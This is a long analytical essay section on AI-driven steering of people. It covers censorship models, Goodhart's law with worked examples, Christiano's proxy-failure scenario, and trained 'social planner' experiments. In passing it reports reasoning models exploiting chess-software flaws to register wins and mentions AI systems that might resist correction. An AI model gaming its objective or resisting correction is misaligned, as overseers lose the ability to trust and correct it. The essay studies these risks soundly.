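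Farrell's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) later called the essay's arguments "plausibility claims" and described a test of a similar idea by the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a model that a Chinese company uses to detect politically sensitive material. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the model was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, and the drop was larger in times of crisis. People who censor themselves for years leave little record of what they might say when they stop. Farrell reports that more data of the same kind hardly helped, but Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, helped a good deal.

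Yang's test is the most direct evidence for the sceptics here, but it concerns how well censors can recognise dissent, not whether they can change minds. It also shows a way round the problem, as long as an uncensored source exists somewhere.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that even with better data, a detector looking for rare threats will flag many harmless people. If ten people in a million are real threats to a regime, a detector that is 99% accurate will catch nearly all of them and flag about 10,000 others. People also change their behaviour. During China's protests against Covid restrictions in November 2022, demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no forbidden words to find.

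Other researchers think the technology strengthens autocrats overall. In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025) argue that face-recognition networks and automated takedowns now amplify autocrats' power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes Chinese platforms that automatically block sensitive posts, which staff used to delete by hand. Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that AI is useful for identifying known people and filtering predictable content. They also note that citizens will censor themselves if they merely believe the state is watching. A government can therefore make people obey without understanding them, and their obedience makes it harder to learn what they think.

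The sceptics can therefore accept that autocracies may control people effectively in ordinary times. If they are right, official measures of loyalty will look best where people are most afraid, and the models will fail when fear suddenly lifts, because people will then start doing things that are not in the data.

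## The case that the optimiser will hit the measure and miss the purpose

When people fear their government, high scores on measures of loyalty can be poor evidence that they are loyal. People who hold the third view expect steering to go wrong in this way quite generally, and to get worse the harder a system optimises for the measure.

### Goals that are easy and hard to measure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a well-known version of this argument in Part I of *What failure looks like* (2019). Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. She can try many kinds of persuasion and keep the ones that work, or she can build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search it for actions that lead to a vote for Alice. Both methods work for goals she can easily measure within a short time. But she may instead want to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would bring about the kind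 of society he wants. She can't quickly measure whether she has succeeded at that, so she can't use trial and error to find what works. Christiano concludes that she would have to understand what she is doing and why it should help.

He gives other pairs like this, such as reducing reported crime versus preventing crime, or raising people's reported life satisfaction versus helping them live well. Institutions already find the measurable goal in each pair easier to pursue. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search a huge number of strategies, but only for goals that can be scored.

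In Christiano's story, the proxies work at first, but later optimising them no longer gives people what they care about. A police force told to reduce complaints might at first police better, then start hiding its failures and intimidating people who complain. For a while people notice such things, improve the proxies and ban the worst abuses. Eventually this becomes too complicated for them, and they hand it to systems that also learn by trial and error to optimise something easy to measure. People may be getting richer all this time, so they may never all agree that something has gone wrong.

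Some hard goals can be measured with enough time and money. Someone could, for example, ask Bob five years later whether he is glad he voted for Alice. But his answer would be another proxy, and a system that had five years to influence Bob might change what he is glad about.

### Objections and replies

The economist Robin Hanson objects in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that economists have long studied people who hire agents they cannot fully observe, and have not found that smarter agents serve their employers worse. Economists' models usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, yet the employer's losses in these models tend to be modest. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that she would do worse with cleverer ones.

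Christiano replied that these models make the employer perfectly rational too. An employer who cannot follow her agent's reasoning is in much the same position as one who cannot see what he does. He also thought the young monarch would suffer if the neighbouring kingdom got cleverer advisers, because she would have to leave more and more decisions to her own advisers to keep up. Most of the economists' models also assume that the employer knows every action open to the agent, which the owner of a feed does not. The literature is therefore weak evidence against Christiano. But Hanson also asked for a model in which the losses from smarter agents outgrow the gains, and *What failure looks like* does not contain one.

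Other critics argue from history that people try a new optimiser on everything, notice where it gives silly answers, and stop using it there. The American mathematician George Dantzig, who invented a fast method of optimisation in the late 1940s, once used it to plan his diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list, the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day, and he eventually settled for a common-sense diet. But Dantzig could read the menu before he ate anything, whereas a feed's choices reach people before anybody has reviewed them. The harm from a feed can also be as small as a slightly worse evening, which is much harder to notice than an absurd diet.

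People may also notice a failure and be unable to stop it, and *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) gives several reasons why. A police chief who gives up a biased crime-prediction tool may see reported crime rise and lose her job. Companies lobby to keep a proxy they profit from, and Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying in 2019. The benefits may be real enough that people honestly disagree about whether to stop. Society may also come to depend on the systems, and the systems themselves might resist correction. Clarke compares this to the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because his rivals had them, and trade with the British made people better off at first, but together the chiefs lost much of their control over the future.

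The AI researcher Rohin Shah questioned the police example in a comment on Clarke's post, saying that a biased tool that reduces crime and costs might still be better than biased officers working without it. Clarke accepted this, but added that using the tool now might make it harder to remove later. Shah's point applies widely, because the people an optimiser replaces were often working to numerical targets too.

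Critics have also asked why measurability should matter more than machine learning's other limits, such as its need for large amounts of data. One answer is that a system with too little data usually performs badly on its own measure, so its owner notices the problem, whereas a system with the wrong measure can appear to be doing very well.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Christiano's examples mix several ways a proxy can fail. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. A city that uses a phone app to make its residents fitter could run into all of them.

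*Regressional* failure happens when choosing the highest score selects for noise as well as value. The city tests 300 reminder messages on small groups of residents and adopts the one whose group exercises the most afterwards. The winner is probably a good message that also had a lucky test group, so it will do less well across the whole city than it did in the test.

*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy worked. Suppose the benefit of running $d$ kilometres a week is $d - d^2/100$. The benefit is 9 at 10 km and 16 at 20 km. A straight line through those two points predicts 72 at 100 km, but the true benefit is zero. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute this type of error to a model that is too simple, since the squared term hardly matters at ordinary distances. They distinguish it from a change of regime, in which the relationship itself changes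 beyond some point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because it involves a sharp change in behaviour.

*Causal* failure happens when the city changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Residents who open the app every morning are fitter than average, because organised people tend both to open apps and to exercise. The city offers a prize for opening the app, and people open it more often without getting any fitter, so the number of openings is no longer a useful guide to who is fit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar possibility for chatbots. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, training for length can produce longer answers that are no better.

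*Adversarial* failure involves someone with different aims. If the city pays for each recorded kilometre, some residents will strap their phones to their dogs. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story, possibly a legend, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them.

An adversary can also exploit a selection process that offers him no payment. Suppose an advertising agency writes the city's 300 messages and knows that alarming ones do better in short tests than they deserve. It mentions a client's running shoes only in the alarming messages. The city, selecting for high scores, picks an alarming message and advertises the shoes too. Manheim and Garrabrant model this with two measures:

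$$M_{\text{city}} = V + X, \qquad M_{\text{agency}} = G_{\text{agency}} \times X$$

Here $V$ is the message's value to the city, $X$ is the error in the test, and $G_{\text{agency}}$ is what the agency wants. The agency ties its own goal to the error, so the city advances that goal when it selects messages by their test scores.

The optimiser can also act as an adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged the models it studied too weak to do this. But *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites reasoning models that, when told to beat a chess program, often exploited flaws in the game's software to register a win.

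*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* criticises the scheme, arguing that its "adversarial" category covers too much and that Goodhart's original law does not seem to have been about regressional failure at all. The second objection has some force, because regressional failure, unlike the other kinds, does not by itself give anyone a reason to optimise less, and that difference matters for policy.

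### How much of a high score is luck

Let a message's measured score be its true value plus an error:

$$M = V + X$$

Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent, and each follows a normal distribution centred on zero with the same variance. Swapping $V$ and $X$ would leave everything about $M$ unchanged, so a given total is no more likely to have come from one than from the other. Their expected shares must therefore be equal, and because the shares add up to $M$, each is half of it:

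$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid M] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid M] = \frac{M}{2}$$

If both variances are 1, the best of 300 messages will typically score about 4. A message with that score is worth 2 on average. If the city could see true values, it could typically find a message worth about 2.8, so it loses around 30% of the possible gain to noise. But 2 is better than the 1.5 it could expect from a message that scored 3, and much better than the zero it could expect from one picked at random.

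If the variances differ, the expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid M] = \frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(X)} \times M$$

The same kind of fraction appeared in Lucas's example of household spending. *Embedded Agency* describes regressional failure as the easiest kind to overcome, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. The correction can change the city's choice. Suppose message A scores 4 in a small test whose error has variance 1, while message B scores 3 in a larger test whose error has variance 0.25. A's expected value is 2 and B's is $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$, so the city should choose B.

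### Rare but enormous errors

That reassuring result depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors almost never happen. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on the *tail* of the error, or how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If the tail is long, pushing the measure higher can reduce the true value.

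The table below keeps $V$ normal with variance 1 and compares three independent errors, each with variance 1. The chance of a large error $x$ falls in proportion to $e^{-x^2/2}$ in the first case, $e^{-\sqrt{2}\,|x|}$ in the second and $1/(1+x^2)^2$ in the third.

| Measured score | Expected value, normal error | Expected value, exponential tail | Expected value, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
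| 4 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 1.41 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 8.00 | 1.41 | 0.25 |

With normal error, a message's expected value keeps rising with its score. With the exponential tail, the expected value levels off at about 1.41, so searching for higher scores brings no further gain. With the heavy tail, it peaks at about 1.5 when the score is near 3, then falls towards zero, the value of an average message.

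A message could score 16 because it is worth 8 and has an error of 8, or because it is average and has an error of 16. If errors are normally distributed, the first is far more likely, because a single error of 16 is much rarer than a value of 8 combined with an error of 8. If errors are heavy-tailed, very large errors are uncommon but hardly any messages are worth 8, so nearly every message that scores 16 is ordinary. In a real test, such an error might come from people sharing a message because it was offensive, or from a fault that counted one click thousands of times. At a score of 2, however, the heavy-tailed measure is the best of the three, so a small trial could make it look like the safest one to optimise.

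Maier and colleagues summarise El-Mhamdi and Hoang's work and a later paper as describing three regimes. When the value has a heavier tail than the error, optimisation stays useful. As the error's tail gets heavier relative to the value's, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. The proofs define these regimes partly by the correlation between measure and value among the top scorers:

$$\rho_\alpha = \text{corr}(M, V \mid M \text{ in the top fraction } \alpha)$$

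Optimisation can still help even as the correlation between score and value among top scorers falls towards zero. This happens with normally distributed error, where each extra point of score still brings half a point of value, because the top scorers' scores bunch together while their values still vary.

In the worst cases that Maier and colleagues report, the expected value falls without limit. That cannot happen if the error is independent of the value, because messages selected for high scores are then at least as good, on average, as random ones. The city can end up worse off than with a random choice only if large errors go with low values. Steering can easily produce that combination, for example if a message gets attention by frightening people out of exercising.

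Maier and colleagues argue that the harmful regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because developers cannot write down exactly what they want. They therefore cannot measure the tail of the error or tell in advance where further training will start to do damage. Maier and colleagues call for a limit on how hard anyone optimises such systems. This goes further than the theorems, which cover particular families of distributions. An unknown tail is a reason for caution, but it may turn out to be light. Many measures used in steering also have a ceiling, such as 100% for a click rate, but this does not make them safe, because rare, extreme errors can still account for most of the scores near the top.

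### Neglected effort

A perfectly accurate measure can still mislead if it leaves something out. Suppose a resident has ten free hours a week, which she divides between exercise and seeing friends. The app awards points for exercise and nothing for friends. If $s$ is the number of scored hours, let the value of her week be

$$V(s) = \sqrt{s} + \sqrt{10 - s}$$

Because of the square roots, each extra hour of either activity adds less value than the one before. Exercising more adds value at the rate $1/(2\sqrt{s})$, but it reduces the value of time with friends at the rate $1/(2\sqrt{10-s})$. The two rates are equal at five hours, so an even split is best.

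| Scored hours | Unscored hours | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If the points lead her to exercise for ten hours instead of five, her score doubles and the value of her week falls from 4.47 to 3.16, a loss of 29%. Nearly two-thirds of that loss comes from the tenth hour, when she gives up her last hour with friends. A resident who started at two hours would get healthier and happier with each of the first three hours she added, so a short trial of the app might show only benefits. Measuring her exercise more accurately would not help, because the score already records it perfectly.

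The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the classic analysis of this problem in 1991, for employees who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Stronger rewards for the measured tasks can draw effort away from the others, so an employer who cares about both may do better to pay a fixed wage. A fixed wage works only if people will put some effort into their tasks without a reward. The resident might not start running without points, though she doesn't need them to see her friends.

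*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) also compares the reward a designer gives an AI system to an employment contract, because neither can cover everything that the person writing it cares about.

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell extended the argument to AI in 2020. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes their work as formalising the idea that leaving some of people's preferences out of an AI's goal can be catastrophic once the system uses resources optimally. In the square-root example, the damage is limited, because even a week without friends is worth 3.16. That limit disappears if time with friends is instead worth $\ln(10-s)$, which falls without limit as that time approaches zero. A system that maximises the score will still go from 9.99 to 9.999 hours of exercise, which adds about half a minute to the score and takes 2.3 off the value.

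Whether real losses are limited depends on what the measure omits. A city that left sleep out of its score would do much more damage than one that left out time with friends, since most people could get through a week without seeing their friends. People also tend to resist before they give up the last hour of something they need, and a system that only sends reminders may not be able to overcome that resistance.

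### When a proxy is safe to optimise

The same models suggest when a proxy is reasonably safe. Suppose a clinic tests three reminder letters, counts attendance from its own records, and keeps the letter that brings in the most people for a vaccination they have already agreed to have.

With only three letters to choose from, the clinic is unlikely to find one that scores highly while doing serious harm. If one candidate in 10,000 is like this, a choice among ten random candidates has at most a 0.1% chance of including one. A search through 100,000 is almost certain to include at least one, and its high score makes it more likely to be chosen. The number of available actions therefore matters even when nobody knows how often extreme errors occur.

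The clinic's error also has a light tail, because it counts thousands of patients and each can attend only once. The letters affect little besides attendance, so the count leaves out no obvious effect that matters. Measuring everything that matters would also prevent neglect, but is rarely possible. Patients gain nothing by pretending to attend, so nobody has much reason to game the count. The clinic must still check that the letters get people vaccinated, since letters that only got them to sign the register would be a causal failure.

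Small changes can remove these protections. If the clinic has a language model write a million letters and adapt them to each patient, it may find one that brings people in by terrifying them. If the clinic pays staff for each recorded vaccination, they have a reason to record vaccinations that never happened and to neglect patients who came for something else. The clinic would still be using the same attendance measure, and the figure would probably go up.

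## The case for steering groups towards a goal they endorse

The clinic's patients had already agreed to be vaccinated, so its letters pushed them towards something they wanted. People who hold the fourth view think that steering on those terms could do far more good than it does now. Groups often fail to get what every member wants because each member does better by leaving the effort to others. A fishing village can fish its waters empty even though nobody there wants that. A rule about who gets what can sometimes prevent this, and economists call the search for such rules *mechanism design*.

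Economists usually look for the best rule with equations, but these soon become unmanageable and often rely on the assumption that people are rational. Researchers, many of them at Google DeepMind, have recently trained neural networks to find rules instead. They call such a network a *social planner*, and it sets the payments or connections under which a group interacts.

### Practice on simulated people

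The method has four steps:

1. Researchers pay people to play a game under simple, hand-written rules and record their choices.
2. They train a network to predict what a person will do next from what that person can see. Copies of this network then serve as simulated players.
3. The planner runs the game for the simulated players, usually starting with random decisions, and reinforcement learning shifts it towards decisions that raise its reward.
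4. The researchers stop the training and test the planner on new people, against other rules. The new records can improve the simulated players for another cycle.

Simulated players are necessary because trial and error with people takes so long. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained their planner for up to 50 million rounds. Their human groups took an average of 26.5 minutes to play 15 rounds, so the same training with one human group at a time would have taken almost 170 years.

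A planner that starts at random may also destroy cooperation before it has learned anything. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) describes a planner that avoids this by first copying a hand-written rule, then gradually becoming free to depart from it.

A planner trained in simulation might learn to exploit mistakes in the simulated players, which would be a Goodhart failure with the simulation as the proxy. The simulated players also learned from people who lived under the old rules, so they may not behave as people would under the planner's new rule, which is the problem Lucas warned about. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general paradox, in which researchers need a good model of people to find the mechanism but can't build that model without already having the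 mechanism.

One proposed remedy is to retrain a rule repeatedly on people's votes. The process starts with a random rule, collects people's votes on two successive games under it, trains the next rule to win more votes, and tests that one on new people. After about seven cycles, this produced a rule that people preferred to strong human-designed alternatives.

### Choosing who meets whom

In McKee and colleagues' game, 16 people are each linked to some of the others, their neighbours. Every round, a player either cooperates, which costs her 0.05 per neighbour and gives each neighbour 0.10, or defects and pays nothing. A player with four neighbours, all cooperating, makes 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 by cooperating and 0.40 by defecting. If everyone defects, nobody makes anything. The players played for real money and did not know how many rounds there would be.

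After each round, the planner received the network and everyone's latest choice, then recommended that certain pairs make or break a tie, which players could refuse. The planner's reward combined the players' earnings with a measure of how good its recommendations were, so it did not optimise cooperation directly. Its simulated players were simpler than those in step 2. Each was a formula, fitted to human games, that calculated the player's chance of cooperating from the number of neighbours and how many of them cooperated.

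| Who recommends changes | People | Groups | Cooperation in final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (static network) | 176 | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random rule | 208 | 13 | 57.0% |
| Rule that clusters cooperators | 176 | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 208 | 13 | 77.7% |

Across these conditions, groups began with an average cooperation rate of 69.5%. Only the trained planner raised it.

The clustering rule comes from earlier research on the same kind of game. It cuts defectors off from cooperators and ties cooperators to each other, which protects the cooperators and gives defectors a reason to start cooperating. The trained planner was more conciliatory. It nearly always recommended ties between two cooperators and always recommended breaking ties between two defectors, but when a cooperator and a defector had no tie, it recommended one 58% of the time. It recommended more of these mixed ties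 in the early rounds and protected cooperators more in later ones. Cooperators ended up in a densely connected centre, while defectors ended up at the edge with a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators.

Under this planner, defectors never earned less on average than cooperators, so the threat of losing money does not explain why people kept cooperating. McKee and colleagues suggest that people also care about fairness and conform to those around them.

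They then tested whether conciliation was the cause. They wrote a short rule that copied the pattern, with a 4.8% chance of recommending that a cooperator drop a defector in the first round and a 72.2% chance in the last. With 224 new people, it worked about as well as the neural network. A second rule created as many ties as the trained planner but ignored how people had behaved, and cooperation fell. A third rule created as many ties as possible, and cooperation fell steeply. Somebody who noticed that the successful groups were well connected and then optimised for connections would have run into the causal kind of Goodhart failure.

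### Sharing a common pool

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, gave a planner control over money. Four people share a pool of at most 200 "flowers". Each round, the planner divides flowers from the pool among them. Each player keeps some as earnings and returns the rest, and whatever they return grows by 40%. A pool that falls to zero cannot recover. If $e_{i,t}$ is what player $i$ receives in round $t$ and $c_{i,t}$ is what she returns, the planner's reward is everything the players keep:

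$$\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\,(e_{i,t} - c_{i,t})$$

If the planner hands out the whole pool and everybody returns a share $s$, the pool is multiplied by $1.4s$. It stays level if they return $1/1.4$, or about 71%. Starting from a full pool, each player can then keep about 14 flowers every round. A player who keeps all 50 does better that round but shrinks the pool to 150.

The hand-written rules mixed equal shares with shares in proportion to what each player had just returned. With $R$ for the size of the pool,

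$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

where $c_i$ comes from the previous round. At $w = 1$ everyone gets the same, free riders lose nothing, and only 5% of games reached round 40 with all four players still taking part. At $w = 0$ a player who once returns nothing never receives anything again. Under that rule 60% of games reached the end, but none with all four players.

Under the trained planner, 65% of games reached the end, more than half of them with all four players. Koster and colleagues reported total earnings about 150% higher than under the proportional rule. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same, was just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4, although the planner's reward did not include equality. The planner shared more evenly when the pool was full and became stricter as it ran down. It typically cut off defectors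 for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer.

The team condensed this behaviour into one line, which makes the weight on equal shares depend on the pool:

$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

| Flowers in pool | Weight on equal shares | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | under 0.1 |

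So a free rider gets almost nothing until the others have nearly refilled the pool, then receives enough to start contributing again. In a second experiment, this formula earned players about as much as the trained planner did, with less inequality. Koster and colleagues then retrained the planner on more human games. The new version earned players more than the formula did, but with more inequality.

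Players nevertheless rated the formula as fairer and easier to understand, and were keener to play under it again. This preference is hard to interpret because the researchers had told players under the formula how it would behave, but had told players under the planner only that it aimed to make everybody as much money as possible. If the preference is genuine, total earnings were an imperfect proxy for what the players wanted.

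### Making votes the objective

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had already trained a planner to win players' votes in a game. Four people contribute coins to a fund, the fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among them. One player receives 10 coins a round, and the other three all receive the same amount, which varies by group from 2 to 10 coins.

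Suppose the three poorer players have 2 coins each and contribute both, while the richer player contributes 5 of her 10. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The planner's three main rivals would divide it like this:

| Rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: by coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian: by fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

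Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player gets back only half of what she put in. In the experiments, richer players contributed less under that rule when the other players were worse off. The trained planner's rule was similar, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins.

People played ten rounds under each of two rules and then voted for one. The planner's rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian. In the most unequal groups, it won 47.4% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was not reliably different from a tie. The team also trained 61 former players as referees for about an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won, but 62.4% of new players preferred the planner.

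The planner was trained only on simulated votes. Each simulated player voted according to how much they had received relative to their starting coins, the measure that had best predicted people's votes in pilot games. The planner was therefore optimising a proxy for real votes, and the later elections tested whether that proxy was good enough.

One worry is that a planner that needs votes will exploit the minority. Koster and colleagues trained another planner on simulated players who were rational and self-interested rather than modelled on people, and it did roughly this, paying out mainly to the three poorer players. With real people, the richer player soon stopped contributing and everyone ended up worse off. Most voters (57.2%) preferred the planner trained on imitations of people.

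But the richer player was protected because she could withhold her coins. A minority with nothing to withhold would not have that protection. Koster and colleagues accept that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and suggest writing safeguards into the objective, much as laws protect minorities.

### Low stakes, short games and willing players

All three experiments used paid volunteers in sessions that mostly lasted around half an hour. McKee and colleagues' participants earned an average of $11.79, and those in the voting game earned up to £8. People might well behave differently with a year's wages or a fishing licence at stake. The volunteers had also agreed to take part, which users of a commercial feed have done only nominally.

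Effects that appear in a short game may not last. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) gave people sharing a common resource a default amount to take. A greedy default raised the amount they took and a restrained one lowered it. Both effects wore off, and the restrained default lost its effect sooner.

*AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman et al., 2026) found a more worrying asymmetry among 1,283 people who played a game in small groups. AI assistants tailored their arguments to each player's attitude to sharing. Arguments for cooperation raised contributions, but the effect faded after a few rounds. Excuses for selfishness had a larger effect that lasted much longer. If this holds more widely, these methods would be easier to use for a bad goal than for a good one.

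A planner changes whom people deal with or what they receive, which defaults and arguments don't, so its effects may last longer. The flower game offers some evidence for this. In a fourth experiment, Koster and colleagues had groups play three games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the trained planner and fell under the proportional rule. But three games of about 27 rounds each are a weak test of how people behave after years under a rule.

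The choice of comparisons also favours the planner. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities can often manage shared resources themselves, and laboratory groups contribute more when they can talk, punish free riders or vote to exclude them. Koster and colleagues removed those options to find out what a planner could achieve alone. The planner beat several fixed rules, but it wasn't compared with letting the four people in a group talk to each other.

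### Players who learn the rule

Players can also exploit a forgiving rule. Suppose three players in the flower game return 80% of what they receive, the fourth always keeps everything, and the one-line formula divides the pool. In the first four rounds the fourth player receives about 50, 1, 11 and 37 flowers. He makes 99 in total, while each of the others makes about 44. If he had returned 80% like them, he would have made 40.

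Real players would probably not be so patient with him. Koster and colleagues told players that the formula gives to everyone when flowers are plentiful, and it still outperformed the proportional rule, so cheating of this kind cannot have been common enough to ruin it. But those players had one short game to work out a scheme and no way to share it. A public rule that ran for years would give people much more time and reason to look for such a scheme.

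Tacchetti and colleagues concede that neither the finished rules nor the training process is guaranteed to withstand strategic players. They think it may be possible to train a player to disrupt a planner. People who know that a planner will learn from their behaviour could also act differently to influence what it learns. For example, fishermen might catch less than they need during a trial if they expected the trial to determine next year's payments for restraint.

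The voting game was designed so that nobody could gain by voting against the rule they preferred. Unlike in most real elections, each of the four votes added 25 percentage points to the chance that the rule it backed would govern the bonus rounds.

Tacchetti and colleagues also warn that models that imitate past behaviour will miss moments when a whole group shifts at once. Their example is the telephone, which spread much faster once enough people had one.

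### Who chooses the goal

None of the players chose what the planner would optimise. In the network and flower games, the researchers assumed that people wanted higher earnings, which is reasonable in a game played for money. In the voting game, people could choose between two ways of dividing the fund, but the researchers chose the game, the voters and majority rule, and they decided that one player would receive 10 coins and the others 2.

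Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to AI researchers who call work on voting "democratic" without engaging with political philosophy. An article on AI and deliberation in Communications of the ACM makes the same complaint about Democratic AI by name. Tacchetti and colleagues largely agree. They write that training on votes gives only a limited version of democracy, without deliberation, institutions or representative leaders. They suggest choosing participants more carefully, using better voting rules and perhaps using language models to help people deliberate. Each would help a planner learn what a group wants, but somebody would still have to decide who belongs to the group.

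McKee and colleagues ask who should direct and fund such systems, and argue that communities must be able to resist or withdraw from them. Players in their experiment could reject any recommendation, although a right to refuse is worth less when everyone else has accepted. In the flower game, a player the planner cut off could not appeal or go elsewhere. Koster and colleagues say their results do not support government by AI. They see the planner as a tool for designing policies, which elected representatives would then carry out.

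This division of labour is difficult when the planner is opaque, because a representative can hardly defend a rule that nobody can explain. The researchers deliberately handicapped the planner in the voting game by giving it no memory, which let them draw its whole policy as a simple chart. The short rules that McKee's and Koster's teams extracted from their planners go further, because people could debate and amend them without running a neural network.

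In 2025, Tacchetti and colleagues described the field as largely at the proof-of-concept stage and its designs as not ready for real use. One reason for caution is their example of a planner that, using no human data, set marginal tax rates for simulated workers above 50% for every income group and as high as 80% for people on lower incomes. Koster and colleagues suggest looking for uses where data already exist and experiments would be safe, such as managing queues in an amusement park.

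## Whether steering requires a model of the people steered

The planners that raised cooperation trained on simulated players, so they depended on a model that could predict people's behaviour. People who hold the first view think a system needs much less, because it can try things and keep whatever works. Theorems dating back to 1970 seem to contradict this view, because they imply that a successful controller must contain a model of whatever it controls.

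### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that building a model is compulsory for anyone who wants to control a complex system well. In their set-up, a system is in some state $S$, a regulator responds with an action $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. The regulator succeeds if outcomes vary as little as possible, which Conant and Ashby measure by entropy:

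$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 1 bit if two outcomes are equally likely, 0.47 bits if one of them happens 90% of the time, and zero if the outcome never varies.

Suppose that in one state of the system, a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that these lead to different outcomes. It could reduce the variation by always taking the action whose outcome is more common overall, so it cannot have been optimal. All the actions that an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Any remaining variety in its actions is pointless, and the simplest optimal regulator takes just one action in each state:

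$$R = h(S)$$

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are a function of the system's states. This is a very weak sense of "model". Suppose a government wants empty streets and imposes a curfew that everybody obeys. The outcome never varies, so the curfew is an optimal regulator. It is also a function of what citizens had planned to do, although it gives the same answer for every plan. By this definition, the curfew is a model of the citizens even if the government doesn't know what any of them wanted.

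Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that the proof of the good regulator theorem shows only that the regulator follows a deterministic policy, which is not meaningful evidence of a model. In a 2021 post, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth also objects that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state perfectly, so it never has to infer it. A regulator that only copied the state would count as a model of it.

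Conant and Ashby qualify the claim in their title. They say that some optimal regulators are not models, though all of these are unnecessarily complicated. They also admit that "model" has many definitions, and that it might seem possible to make their title true just by choosing the right one.

### Two attempts to repair it

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, keep the slogan but change what it means to have a model. They start with an agent, an environment, and a set of combined states that count as good. The agent is a good regulator if, within the good set, there is some smaller set $R$ that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can then attribute beliefs to the agent. When the agent is in state $x$, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states $y$ that can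 accompany $x$ in that smaller set:

$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in R\,\}$$

Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, even if the regulator can observe only part of that environment. These beliefs change consistently as the regulator acts and receives information, although it may forget things. Every good regulator has a model in this sense, but the model depends on how the observer chooses to interpret the regulator, and it may be trivial.

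One example of a trivial model is a doorstop, which does its job without ever changing. An observer can say it believes the door is within the acceptable range, but it never revises that belief, whereas a detective revises beliefs with every clue. An app that sends everybody the same reminder at nine each morning is close to the doorstop, while a feed that updates its record of a reader after every click is closer to the detective. The theorem applies to both, so it does not show how much a system must learn about people to steer them.

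Wentworth instead looks for conditions that force a regulator to keep a substantial model. In his version, information arrives in two stages, and the regulator must choose what to remember from the first stage before it knows what decision it will face. It must keep no more than it needs to decide optimally. If the possible decisions are varied enough, the information it keeps must be equivalent to a probability for each state the system might be in.

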